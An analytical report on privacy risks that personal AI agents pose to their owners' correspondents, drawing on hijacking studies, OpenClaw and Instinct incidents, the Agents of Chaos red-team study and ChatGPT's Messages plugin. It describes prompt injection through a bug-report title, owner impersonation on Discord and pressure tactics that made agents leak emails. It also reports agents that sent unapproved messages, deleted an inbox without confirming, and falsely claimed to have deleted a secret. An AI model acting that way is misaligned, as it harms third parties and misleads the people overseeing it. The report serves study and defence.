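In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), Bursztein, Benko and colleagues studied cases from 2011 to 2014 in which criminals took over Google accounts and worked through them by hand. The hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting. They mostly searched the mail for financial terms, above all "wire transfer", and looked through the contacts to see how many people they could target. If the account seemed promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes on it. Of 200 messages the researchers reviewed from hijacked accounts, 65% were scams, typically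 a story about a robbery abroad and a plea for a loan, and 35% were attempts to steal passwords.

Using data from November 2011, the researchers compared 3,000 contacts of hijacked accounts with 3,000 random active users. Over the next 60 days, the contacts were hijacked 36 times as often as the random users.

The danger to contacts was probably real, but the 36-fold ratio is imprecise. Google saw about nine such hijackings per million active users per day in 2012 and 2013. At that rate, 3,000 random users would suffer only 1.6 hijackings in 60 days, so one case more or less in the comparison group would change the ratio a great deal. A rate 36 times higher would mean about 58 hijackings, or roughly 2% of the contacts. Some of those hijackings may also have had a common cause. If criminals sent the same fake login page to everyone at a university, they could hijack several friends without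 using one friend's account to reach another.

Hijackers also tried to stop owners from warning their contacts. Some changed the password or deleted the contact list, while others set up filters that hid the replies. A thief who uses a token doesn't need to lock the owner out, so the owner may not notice.

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) analysed 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent from their work accounts between April and October 2018. Using an automatic detector and reports from users, the researchers found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails (messages meant to trick people, usually into giving up a password) to 101,276 recipients. Only 41,740 of the recipients were colleagues, so most of the people at risk worked elsewhere. The researchers had picked some organisations because they had already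 reported such attacks, but among the 69 chosen at random, 10 had at least one attack in the seven months.

At least 17 of the hijackers (11%) got into other accounts at the same organisation, taking over at least 23 in total. That is about 0.15 new accounts for each hijacked one, well below the threshold of one that a worm needs to keep growing. The true number is probably higher, because Ho and colleagues could not see accounts taken over at other organisations or those the hijackers never used for phishing.

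Most of the hijackers made little use of what they could read. Only 7% of the incidents involved a message tailored to the recipient or the organisation, and only 44 of the 154 hijackers focused on the account's recent contacts. Asking whether a message was genuine didn't protect people, because 27 of the 107 hijackers who received replies answered with reassurances such as "Yes I sent it to you".

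Ho and colleagues suggest that tailoring messages to each recipient may not have been worth the intruders' extra time. An AI model can now search years of mail and write a convincing message to each contact in seconds, so intruders have less reason to send everyone the same text. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, Rauch suspected that AI had sped up the attack on Vercel, but the only evidence he gave was the intruder's speed and knowledge of the company.

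## OpenClaw and Instinct: incidents and experiments with personal agents

OpenClaw and Instinct, two personal agents that attracted attention in 2026, both sent messages their owners had not approved. Researchers have also persuaded OpenClaw agents to give strangers other people's mail. The Vercel breach, by contrast, apparently involved a stolen token rather than a misbehaving agent.

### What OpenClaw can reach

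Peter Steinberger introduced the open-source agent OpenClaw in November 2025. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to the owner's digital life. It can manage an inbox and calendar and connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Teams.

OpenClaw can also act without a new request. By default it starts up every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which may include answering email, and owners can schedule other tasks. A mistake can therefore affect other people while the owner is asleep.

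### Malfunctions

At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, the agent sent over 500 messages to him and his wife, and unwanted messages to other people in his contacts. Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, so this was a malfunction. It is not public how many contacts received messages or what the messages said, but they were probably only a nuisance to most of those contacts.

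Boyd's contacts could at least see that something was wrong. They could keep the messages as proof that they came from Boyd's account, but the messages would not prove that software had sent them. Only Boyd could turn the agent off. His contacts could block him, but then they would miss anything he wrote himself.

Steinberger told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was unfinished and "meant for tech savvy people that know what they are doing". He said the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines. This is a fair answer to Boyd, who chose the software and was able to patch its code afterwards, but not to his contacts, who had no guidelines to read.

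Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting her entire inbox anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Deleting received mail usually does less harm to the senders, because they have their own copies. But a sender waiting for a reply would not know that their request had been deleted, and could not have prevented it.

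### Exposed control panels and an unwanted installation

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that their owners had left open to the internet. According to O'Reilly, anyone who reached a misconfigured panel could read the agent's passwords and OAuth secrets and download months of private messages. An intruder could also impersonate the owner to their contacts or insert messages into ongoing conversations. This was a demonstrated weakness, and Krebs on Security names no victim. The Dutch data protection regulator warned of similar dangers in February 2026.

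An intruder with this much control could also change what the agent shows its owner. Suppose Ben is discussing a holiday with Ana when the intruder uses her account to ask him to send the deposit to a new bank account. Ben replies to ask if the request is genuine. If Ana reads her messages only through the agent, the intruder can hide Ben's question from her and answer it, much as hijackers of work email accounts did in 2018. Ben would do better to phone her. If he has already paid, he can use the forged message to show only that it came from Ana's account, and any trace of the intruder is likely to be on her computer, not his.

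There is less public evidence of attacks on owners. An executive at the security company Armis told Bloomberg that customers had suffered breaches through OpenClaw, but gave no details. A better documented attack used OpenClaw as its payload. On 28 January an attacker filed a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, with an instruction hidden in the title. The AI model that Cline used to sort bug reports read the instruction, and the attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update.

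As a result, thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw with full system access. Their users had not agreed to have an agent, let alone asked their contacts for consent. Krebs on Security does not report that any of these copies wrote to anyone, so harm to contacts was only a possibility.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how agents treat people other than their owners. Six OpenClaw agents had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and broad control over isolated machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

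Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. The study calls everyone else a "non-owner". In ordinary use, a non-owner might be a friend with a reasonable request or a thief posing as a friend, and the agent has to tell them apart.

Some problems arose without any attack. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction didn't specify when to stop. Fixing this took several days of corrections. Recipients of the duplicate replies could have complained, but only the owner could change the instruction.

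### Private details in forwarded mail

To test whether an agent would protect secrets, Shapira and colleagues invented an owner called Daniel Varga and gave him an agent, Jarvis. They planted his social security number, bank account number and medical details in an email exchange about returning shoes. A researcher posing as someone who needed help with an urgent project then asked for the information. Jarvis refused to give just the social security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with all the planted details included.

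The refusal apparently depended on how the researcher worded the request, not on what the answer would contain. This protects correspondents poorly, because their secrets usually appear within messages about something else.

Varga's mailbox also held a conversation containing a personal secret about Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, who was acting as one of his correspondents. Jarvis left this conversation out of its first list of emails, but included it when the researcher asked for a complete one. The complete list revealed that the conversation existed, though not necessarily the secret. Jarvis might have released the conversation itself in response to a request like the one that obtained the shoe email.

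Another agent, Ash, disclosed more of other people's email. A researcher complained that an email had gone missing, accused Ash of a privacy violation and said that time was running out. Ash apologised and listed the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When asked for the text as well, it handed over nine emails unrelated to the researcher.

In real life, the people who had written those nine emails would have noticed nothing, because their messages would still be in the mailbox and the agent would have sent the copies to someone else in a separate chat. To prove the leak, they would need the owner to find that chat and show it to them. The owner might prefer not to, since the chat would also show whose agent had caused the leak.

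### Impersonating an owner

One researcher tried to take control of Ash by changing a Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. This failed in the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, because Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash did not have access to the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted its memory and settings files and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

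Those files included records of Ash's dealings with people. An attacker who used an agent to deceive someone could later delete such records, destroying some of the evidence the victim would need. Discord would still have its own copy of the chat, but a victim outside the private channel could not open it.

Giving the agent its owner's permanent Discord ID would help prevent this, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the ID works only on Discord. An agent that also takes instructions by email or text needs a reliable way to recognise its owner on each channel.

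After the two weeks ended, Shapira used the same trick to make Ash spread a false accusation. Posing as Chris, Shapira told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation did not target a real person. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it.

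Several recipients contacted Shapira within minutes. Recipients of a false accusation can question it, but the person accused may not be on the mailing list and might be the last to hear about it. That person could not make the recipients forget the accusation, but could collect copies from them, which is better evidence than the victim of a silent leak would have. Proving who was responsible would be harder, because the agent's owner could truthfully deny writing the message and the impostor's instructions would be in a private channel.

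### Asking the agent to put things right

Someone who suspects an agent has mishandled their information might ask the agent itself for help. In two of the cases this went badly.

In the first, Shapira, acting as a non-owner, gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret. Ash said it would reply only by email, but mentioned the secret's existence in a public Discord channel. Shapira then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting individual messages, so after more pressure, and after asking Shapira twice for approval, it reset its own mail program and falsely told Shapira that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still on the mail provider's website and had to reinstall Ash's mail program.

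In the second case, Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their permission. One of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, a sensible remedy, but Alex was testing how far guilt would push the agent and rejected each offer as inadequate. Ash then deleted the researchers' details from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. It also said that "the record is gone" while the names were still in its current conversation. The episode ended with Ash staying on the server, after the owner said that the server belonged to Ash and told Ash to remove anyone who wanted it gone.

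Correspondents need some way to complain, but an attacker could exploit an agent that does whatever an upset person demands. As a compromise, the agent could grant requests that are easy to undo and affect only the person asking, such as a request to stop messaging them, and pass the rest to the owner. A correspondent with a serious complaint would still depend on the owner to read it and act.

Shapira and colleagues think such failures arise partly because agents have no reliable model of whom they serve and whom else their actions affect. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. This disadvantages quiet correspondents, and people who don't know about the agent can't make any demands of it.

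### Where the agents resisted

The agents also refused several harmful requests. Jarvis would not change a bank account number in a stored email, even when a researcher argued that it must have been given server access for that purpose. This refusal could protect a correspondent, because a thief can steal a payment by changing the account number on a real invoice. In another test, an agent refused to publish a fake system announcement telling other agents to send out their identifiers and spread false information. It decoded the hidden text and recognised what the instructions would do. It also ignored similar instructions in an image.

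Ash refused to forge an email from Shapira's address, despite assurances that the exercise was harmless. But two weeks later it sent the false accusation from its own account. An attacker who controls an agent connected to its owner's mailbox doesn't need to forge an email either, because the agent can write from the owner's real address.

In one case, the agents were right to refuse a request, but their reasoning was poor. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim at once. When challenged, they messaged the owner's Discord account and were told that nothing was wrong. An impostor in control of that account would have told them the same thing. The agents also agreed with each other, which made them more confident without adding new evidence.

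### What the case studies can show

The study aimed to find weaknesses, and one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. The study doesn't give failure rates. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. *ClawWorm* and *Mind Viruses* repeated their tests many times, so they are better evidence of how often particular attacks work.

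OpenClaw advises against having one agent serve several users, and advises owners to keep untrusted people out of channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice, which made the agents easier to reach. They also gave the agents more control over their machines than the default settings allow. Ash and Jarvis both released emails to people who contacted them on Discord, so these cases don't show that a stranger could have got the same messages by email. Keeping strangers out of the agents' chats would have blocked the routes used, but anyone who knows an agent's email address can still write to it.

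The most serious leaks came from agents running on Kimi K2.5, but this isn't good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was safer. The two groups of agents had different owners and faced different tests, and the Opus agents, Doug and Mira, also carried out many requests from strangers. Both models are now behind the best available. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but they would still need a way to find out who was asking.

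### Instinct's unapproved email

Instinct, made by the US company Spear Street Technology, is a hosted agent that its owners instruct by text message. In August 2026 it was still open only to invited testers. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the agent connects to email, messages and calendars and has access to audio, location and screen data.

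Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking her first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* dates the incident to 21 August and describes the email as innocuous. Stanton disconnected her email because she no longer trusted the agent. Nobody reported an attack. Instinct malfunctioned if it was supposed to ask first. Otherwise, the fault was in its design or in how clearly it explained to her that it could send such emails without asking.

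The recipient got an ordinary email from Stanton's real address and had no reason to doubt it. The database lists Stanton, Instinct's users and email account holders among those allegedly harmed, but not recipients. Leaving them out is reasonable when the email is harmless. But suppose an agent accepts a builder's quote without its owner's approval, and the builder turns down other work as a result. The owner then says the agent sent the acceptance by mistake. The builder has the email but cannot check this claim, and an owner who had simply changed their mind could say the same thing. The provider's logs might show what happened, if the builder could get them.

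Spear Street responded that it took its first users' security concerns seriously and had changed Instinct to block certain actions. The changes may help people who receive mail from Instinct's users, but these recipients cannot check which actions are blocked. Stanton could protect herself by disconnecting Instinct, but a recipient would have to persuade each user to disconnect it.

### Emails that Instinct kept

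Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and found three hours later that it could still summarise her emails. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, describes this as continued access to inboxes. According to a more careful account in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1675*, the Google connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of emails for later searches, and the latest email it had stored was from before the disconnection.

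Instinct therefore had no confirmed access to new mail, so people who wrote to Vo after the disconnection were probably safe from it. People who had written earlier were still exposed, because their messages remained on a company's servers after Vo, the only person who had agreed to this, had withdrawn her permission. She discovered the copies because Instinct summarised them for her. The senders had no similar sign that the company had their messages, so they couldn't ask it to delete them.

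The OECD monitor classified the events as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because no actual harm had been documented. The classification fits the public evidence, but if only owners can see what an agent does, harm to correspondents will often go undocumented.

### Instinct's terms and other people's words

Spear Street revised its privacy policy on 26 August, five days after both incidents. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) uses "you" to mean the user, including where it explains choices about data. Under the policy, Instinct may process the content of any emails and private messages the user gives it access to, which includes what other people wrote.

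Spear Street may use some of this information to train AI models unless the user opts out. Opting out affects only future training, so the company can keep using models it has already trained on the user's information. Even after an opt-out, it can train on material flagged for a safety review. A correspondent who objects has to ask the user to change the setting, and the company may already have trained on the information by then.

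The policy makes an exception for information received directly from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Spear Street promises not to train AI models on this information or use it for advertising, in line with Google's rules. If Ben emails Ana's Gmail account, the copy that Instinct gets from Google should not be used for training. If he sends the same words through another messaging service, the exception does not apply. It also may not apply if Instinct captures his email from Ana's screen, which SC Media reports it can do. Ben's protection depends on technical details that he can't see and Ana may not understand.

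SC Media also reports that Instinct's terms of service give the company a perpetual licence to train AI models on users' materials. But the writer of an email normally owns the copyright in it, so Ana can't license Ben's words just because they are in her mailbox. Before he could object, Ben would have to discover that the company had used them.

Regulators can sometimes act before someone like Ben complains. Ireland's data protection regulator says several technology companies have dropped plans to train AI on private messages that their agents read (Touil 2026, *Irish DPC*). Such a decision protects correspondents even if they have never heard of the companies.

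An owner who only disconnects Instinct may leave copies of the data behind, as Vo's case showed. Under the privacy policy, users can revoke Instinct's access to Google and also request deletion of the data, or they can delete their Instinct account along with the Google data it collected. Google's new terms for AI agents require them to delete data when a user disconnects them, which would solve this problem for Gmail if Google enforces the terms.

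Spear Street can probably afford better safeguards. Dotson (2026) reported the investment on 28 September, about five weeks after the two incidents, in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*. Someone who writes to an Instinct user also has a company to contact, unlike someone whose friend runs OpenClaw at home. Ben could ask Spear Street whether it holds any of his messages, and European law, where it applies, would often entitle him to an answer. But to answer, the company might have to search its users' stored mail for his name, and a full reply could reveal which of his friends use Instinct.

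## ChatGPT's access to Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released an optional plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send texts through the Messages app on a Mac. The app handles SMS and its successor RCS as well as iMessage, Apple's encrypted service, so it also holds texts from people who have never owned an Apple device. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the plugin is for Macs with Apple's own processors and works with two agents, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Anthropic had already added a similar extension for Claude in March, described in *Read and Send iMessages* (2026).

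Unlike the complaints about Instinct, which came from its owners, the main complaint about the Messages plugin has been on behalf of the people who text its users.

### What the owner allows

The owner has to install the plugin and then change several Mac settings. Full Disk Access lets ChatGPT open files that macOS normally protects, including the database that stores Messages history. AppleScript lets one program give commands to another, and Accessibility lets a program read and operate what is on the screen. ChatGPT also needs the names of the owner's contacts. As Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* remarked, nobody would install the plugin by accident. But an owner may not realise that Full Disk Access also covers files unrelated to Messages, such as stored mail.

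OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads Messages only when the owner's request calls for it and doesn't index the history in advance (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). If Ana asks for a summary of her chat with Ben, ChatGPT reads that chat, but other requests reach much further. For example, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to find birthdays in Messages and add them to a calendar (MacRumors, 2026), which could mean searching every conversation Ana has. In a group chat, one member's plugin exposes what everyone wrote (The Next Web, *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*).

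ChatGPT normally shows the owner each message and its recipients, and waits for approval before sending. According to iClarified (2026), the owner can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat", and can later revoke the second option in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI warns that the second option removes the final review. Because it applies to one chat at a time, an attacker who steers ChatGPT through prompt injection should be able to send unreviewed messages only to approved chats. But owners will probably approve their partners, parents and closest friends first, and those people are the least likely to doubt a request for money.

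Reports disagreed about whether the approval step can fail. OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a security flaw that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. The Next Web also reported a defect in the safety mechanism. But according to iClarified, the known issue arises when a task has full access or otherwise disables approval prompts, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT sends unapproved messages under the default settings.

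### Where the messages go

The ChatGPT desktop app stores conversations on the owner's computer by default, according to OpenAI, so any texts that ChatGPT quotes in a conversation stay there too. Sataua reports that if the owner saves a conversation in the cloud, the texts in it may remain on OpenAI's servers until the owner deletes them, and ChatGPT may also draw on them for its saved memories.

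A text stored on the Mac can still leave it. The software that searches the database runs on the Mac, but ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI therefore processes the conversation even if it doesn't keep a copy, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* explains. The Next Web criticised OpenAI's release notes for not specifying which parts of a conversation leave the Mac. If Ana asks when Ben's flight lands, the model needs only one message to answer, but the software might send it the whole chat.

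It is also unclear whether OpenAI trains its models on these texts. Proton, which sells encrypted mail and other privacy products, warns that OpenAI can do so because training is on by default for personal accounts. Proton assumes that OpenAI treats texts from the plugin like anything else in a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI's assurance about local storage doesn't rule out training, since a company could in principle train on text it has processed even if it doesn't keep the owner's conversation. As with Instinct, only the owner can turn training off.

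Computer History, a related feature, records what an owner does in chosen apps so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises owners to pause it during sensitive communications "unless the people involved have agreed". The same advice would suit the Messages plugin, but it would be much harder to follow. An owner can pause a recording before a delicate conversation, whereas the plugin searches messages from years ago, some of them from people the owner no longer speaks to.

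OpenAI's release notes listed no change to the plugin between its launch and 10 September. On 27 October the company added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, according to OpenAI's *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of its release notes. These plugins also work on the web and on iPhones, so an owner can connect an iCloud mailbox without a Mac.

### Why encryption does not keep ChatGPT out

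Suppose Ben sends Ana an iMessage about a biopsy. His phone encrypts it into scrambled text that can be read only with a secret key. Apple's servers pass on the scrambled text but don't have the key. Ana's Mac does, so it decrypts the message and saves it in the Messages database, where ChatGPT can read it without breaking the encryption.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) strictly defines end-to-end encryption as a promise that nobody except the sender and intended recipients will learn anything about a message, even its first letter. By that standard, a summary of Ben's text on a company's server is as much of a problem as the text itself.

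Knodel and colleagues think AI features can be compatible with end-to-end encryption under certain conditions. Processing should happen on the user's device whenever possible. If it happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the messages, and the system should use them only to fulfil that user's requests. The plugin seems to fail the condition about third parties, because OpenAI's models need readable text. It does follow their recommendation that AI features be off until the user turns them on.

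The difference matters most when someone else wants the messages. Apple can't hand over the contents of an encrypted chat that it can't read. But if Ana has saved a ChatGPT conversation that quotes the chat, the police could ask OpenAI for it, and a hacker could steal it. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, calls this a "side door" around the encryption. The side door exists only if there is a stored copy, so OpenAI's default of keeping conversations on the Mac reduces the danger.

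Widespread encryption also protects people who have good reasons to hide something. As Knodel and colleagues note, a journalist's source attracts no suspicion by using encrypted messages if everyone else uses them too. If many people connect agents to their chats, the source can no longer take that protection for granted and may have to ask each contact whether they have connected one, which might itself attract attention.

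### Is it spyware?

Walsh told Sataua that the plugin can function like spyware for people who rely on private communication. If he installed it, he said, the people he messages "will never know" that a third party had access, because nothing would notify them. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the security company Lookout, found the term "spyware" "a little too strong". Spyware normally steals information without the user's permission, while this plugin is off until the user turns it on. Richardson still saw "significant risk" in opening a channel that people had considered secure.

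Richardson is right that "spyware" usually describes what software does to the owner of a device. Ana knows what she has installed, and OpenAI has published how it works. But Walsh is describing Ben's position, and Ben is equally unaware of the software whether Ana or a thief installed it. The purposes are less comparable, since people usually use spyware to watch its victims, whereas Ana may only want help finding an address.

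Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation sees "a human trust problem" more than a technical one. Ana could always have taken screenshots of Ben's messages, including those on Signal, and stored them with any cloud provider. Shelton accepts that AI increases the risk, but thinks Ben should mainly ask whether Ana will respect his privacy. Walsh replies that a screenshot breaks someone's trust without letting a third party into the conversation. Taking a screenshot also involves choosing a particular message, whereas an owner who asks ChatGPT for every birthday may not think about the other messages it reads while looking for them.

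### Two clients and their lawyer

One person's choice to give ChatGPT access to Apple Messages can put attorney-client privilege at risk. In the United States, this privilege generally lets clients keep confidential legal advice out of court, but they can lose it by sharing the advice with outsiders. *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a post about the plugin by the law firm Holland & Hart, calls the law here unsettled and asks whether the plugin processed messages between lawyer and client, whether this exposed them beyond the client's device, and whether the client behaved like someone who expected confidentiality.

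Suppose Ana and Ben are contesting their father's will and share a lawyer, Carla. In their group chat, Carla explains the weakest part of their case. Ana asks ChatGPT to list everything she has to do this week, and it searches her recent messages, including Carla's advice. The plugin has processed privileged messages and probably sent some of them to OpenAI's servers, at least briefly. The other side could argue that Ana gave up confidentiality when she let an outside company read the chat.

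Carla could reply that Ana used a tool to organise her own affairs, much as clients use webmail, and did not mean to disclose anything. She could also argue that Ana can't give up the privilege on Ben's behalf. These are good arguments, but Ben would have to pay a lawyer to make them because of software he didn't know about. If the advice leaked, winning the argument might keep it out of evidence, but the other side would still know where the case was weak.

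Ben is also exposed if Carla installs the plugin, and he can reasonably expect more of her because keeping clients' secrets is part of her job. Holland & Hart advises lawyers to talk to clients about who else can reach their messages, use only the firm's devices for client communication and avoid texting about highly sensitive matters. It also recommends keeping approval on for each message ChatGPT sends, which would stop it from texting the wrong person unnoticed but wouldn't limit what it reads. Wiretap law probably wouldn't help Ben either, because the messages would already have arrived when ChatGPT read them.

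### Imitating someone from old messages

A large archive also makes it easier to imitate the people in it. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that impersonated one of the researchers, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. For each reply, the system looked up the 50 most relevant passages from the old conversations. The researchers then had 20 of his friends chat with pairs of participants and guess which one was really him.

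The system won 7 of 10 rounds against a friend pretending to be the man, and 7 of 20 against the man himself. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance. But only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, and the system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models. An intruder who copied Ana's archive would have good material for writing to Ben in her style.

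The intruder would also have years of Ben's own messages, and could use them to imitate him to people he and Ana both know. To avoid harming the author's correspondents, Wellyanto and colleagues replaced the senders' names with codes, destroyed the messages at the end of the study, and had someone watch each chat in case the system revealed a friend's information, which it never did. An ordinary owner who connects an agent to Messages is unlikely to do any of this.

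### Controls for the other participant

A few messaging services give people some control over what others do with a shared conversation. In 2025, WhatsApp introduced "advanced chat privacy", a setting that, when turned on for a chat, stops participants from exporting the chat, saving its photos and videos automatically, or using its messages with WhatsApp's AI features. But the setting restricts only WhatsApp's own functions. If the app keeps a readable copy of the chat on Ana's Mac, an agent with Full Disk Access can open that file without exporting the chat.

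On Windows 11, Signal's screen security marks the app's window as protected content, so other programs' screenshots of it come out blank. Signal turned this on by default in 2025 in response to Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly takes screenshots. The default protects Ana's correspondents even if they do nothing, but Ana can turn it off without their knowing. It protects only what is on the screen. Signal encrypts its stored message history, which makes the history harder to read than Apple's Messages database. But the app has to decrypt the history to show it to Ana, and an agent that can run any program as Ana may be able to decrypt it too.

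Signal also offers disappearing messages, which protect better against a search of old conversations because they leave less to find. They can't remove anything an agent has already read and saved elsewhere.

Message exports could follow the rule that Wellyanto and colleagues found on dating platforms, which let people download only the messages they had sent. That rule would make an assistant for Messages much less useful, since Ana's half of a conversation often makes little sense without Ben's. It would also achieve nothing on a Mac that already holds both halves.

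If people can't keep a contact's agent out of their conversations, the agent could at least disclose its presence. Fight for the Future (2026), a US digital rights group, warns that an AI agent "compromises anyone who contacts the person who installs it", and urges people to avoid agents if they communicate with anyone the government might want to watch. But people at risk have no way of knowing which of their contacts have followed that advice unless the agents disclose themselves.

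An iMessage plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already signs the messages it sends unless the owner turns the signature off. A signature doesn't reveal an agent that only reads messages. To cover reading, ChatGPT could post a notice in a chat before opening it for the first time, then wait a day for objections. This would irritate people in busy groups, and it would tell everyone that Ana uses an assistant, which she might want to keep private if she needs one because of a disability. An agent that Ana ran herself could leave the notice out.

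Anthropic's *iMessage* describes another control in the Claude Code plugin, a list of the contacts who may reach the assistant. The list protects Ana from strangers who might try to give the assistant instructions, but Ben has no equivalent list of the assistants that may read his messages.

A messaging service could ask each participant for consent. Knodel and colleagues say developers of AI features need to consider group consent. Ben might mark his chats as closed to AI, and Messages would pass this setting on to Ana's device. In a group, requiring everyone's agreement would often block AI access entirely. If each person independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, a group of 5 agrees unanimously 77% of the time, but a group of 50 only 8%. The service could instead hide only the messages of people who refuse, though other members' replies would often reveal what they had said.

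Any program that can open the Messages database on the Mac, where ChatGPT gets texts, could ignore such a mark. Apple would have to lock the database and let other programs read it only through an interface that enforced the marks. The Next Web points out that changing access to the database would break a lot of legitimate software. Ana might lose a backup program she relies on, and copies she had already made would remain readable.

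### Apple's position and its own assistant

Only Apple could make such a change. It did not immediately respond when Sataua asked whether it had expected AI agents to read Messages through existing Mac permissions, and whether it was considering more safeguards. OpenAI says the plugin relies on those permissions and not on a new interface that Apple built for ChatGPT. Apple has also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, according to MacRumors.

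Apple has previously disabled Beeper Mini, an app that connected to iMessage without Apple's permission, and did so repeatedly until the developers gave up. Beeper Mini depended on Apple's servers, where Apple could block it. ChatGPT instead reads messages that have already reached the Mac, with the user's permission.

Apple's *Mac User Guide* leaves the consequences to the user and the app's developer. According to its instructions for letting apps use protected system files, the apps' own terms and privacy policies govern any information they collect. Ben hasn't accepted those terms, and the instructions include no advice for people in his position.

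Apple's own assistant is getting similar access. In August the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that Apple planned to add the same kind of feature to Siri AI in its autumn software updates, and Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* now lists Siri AI as a beta in macOS 27. Siri AI is meant to do simpler work on the device and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that even Apple can't see what they process. If the design works, Ben benefits because no company ends up with a readable copy of his messages. The design doesn't protect him from a mistaken reply or from an owner who searches for things he said years ago, and he still has no say in whether Ana turns the feature on.

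Apple also lets users access ChatGPT through an extension in its own software. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI must not train its models on requests from people who use the extension without a ChatGPT account. Once they sign in, OpenAI's ordinary policies apply, and OpenAI may keep their requests and attachments and train on them. If Ana attaches a screenshot of Ben's message, how OpenAI may handle his words depends on whether she has signed in.

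## Can the owner's consent cover other people?

When Ana presses "Allow", she lets an agent's provider do things with her mailbox that would otherwise wrong her. The mailbox also contains Ben's messages, and he hasn't given permission. Whether Ana's permission can cover him depends on what consent does and exactly what she has permitted.

### What consent changes

Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that valid consent cancels a duty owed to the person who consents. If Ana lets a friend cut her hair, the friend no longer has a duty to her not to cut it. Her consent doesn't change what the friend owes anyone else. In one of Healey's examples, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z not to eat it. If Y eats the salad, Y wrongs Z but not X.

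An agent's owner may have already promised someone else confidentiality. Suppose Ana has promised Ben to keep quiet about his illness. Her mail service lets her connect an agent, and the agent's provider accepts her as a customer, but neither company can release her from her promise to Ben.

People can sometimes consent on someone else's behalf. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of parents, who can let a doctor treat their own young children but not other people's. Ana has no such authority over the adults who write to her.

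Ana may not need Ben's permission for everything she does with his emails. Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* describes the right to privacy as a claim to keep others away from personal information and a power to waive that claim, for instance by sharing the information. Ben waived part of his claim when he wrote to Ana, so he can't complain that she read his email, but how much of the claim he kept is disputed.

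The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her 2020 book that one person's data contain other people's, so "no individual has the moral authority to sell their data" (quoted in Munch and Mainz, *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, 2023). Munch and Mainz reply that this argument may have implausible consequences. If people had a duty not to share facts about themselves that reveal something about others, those others might be justified in harming them to prevent it, as in self-defence. A man could then have grounds to use some force to stop his identical twin from taking a genetic test.

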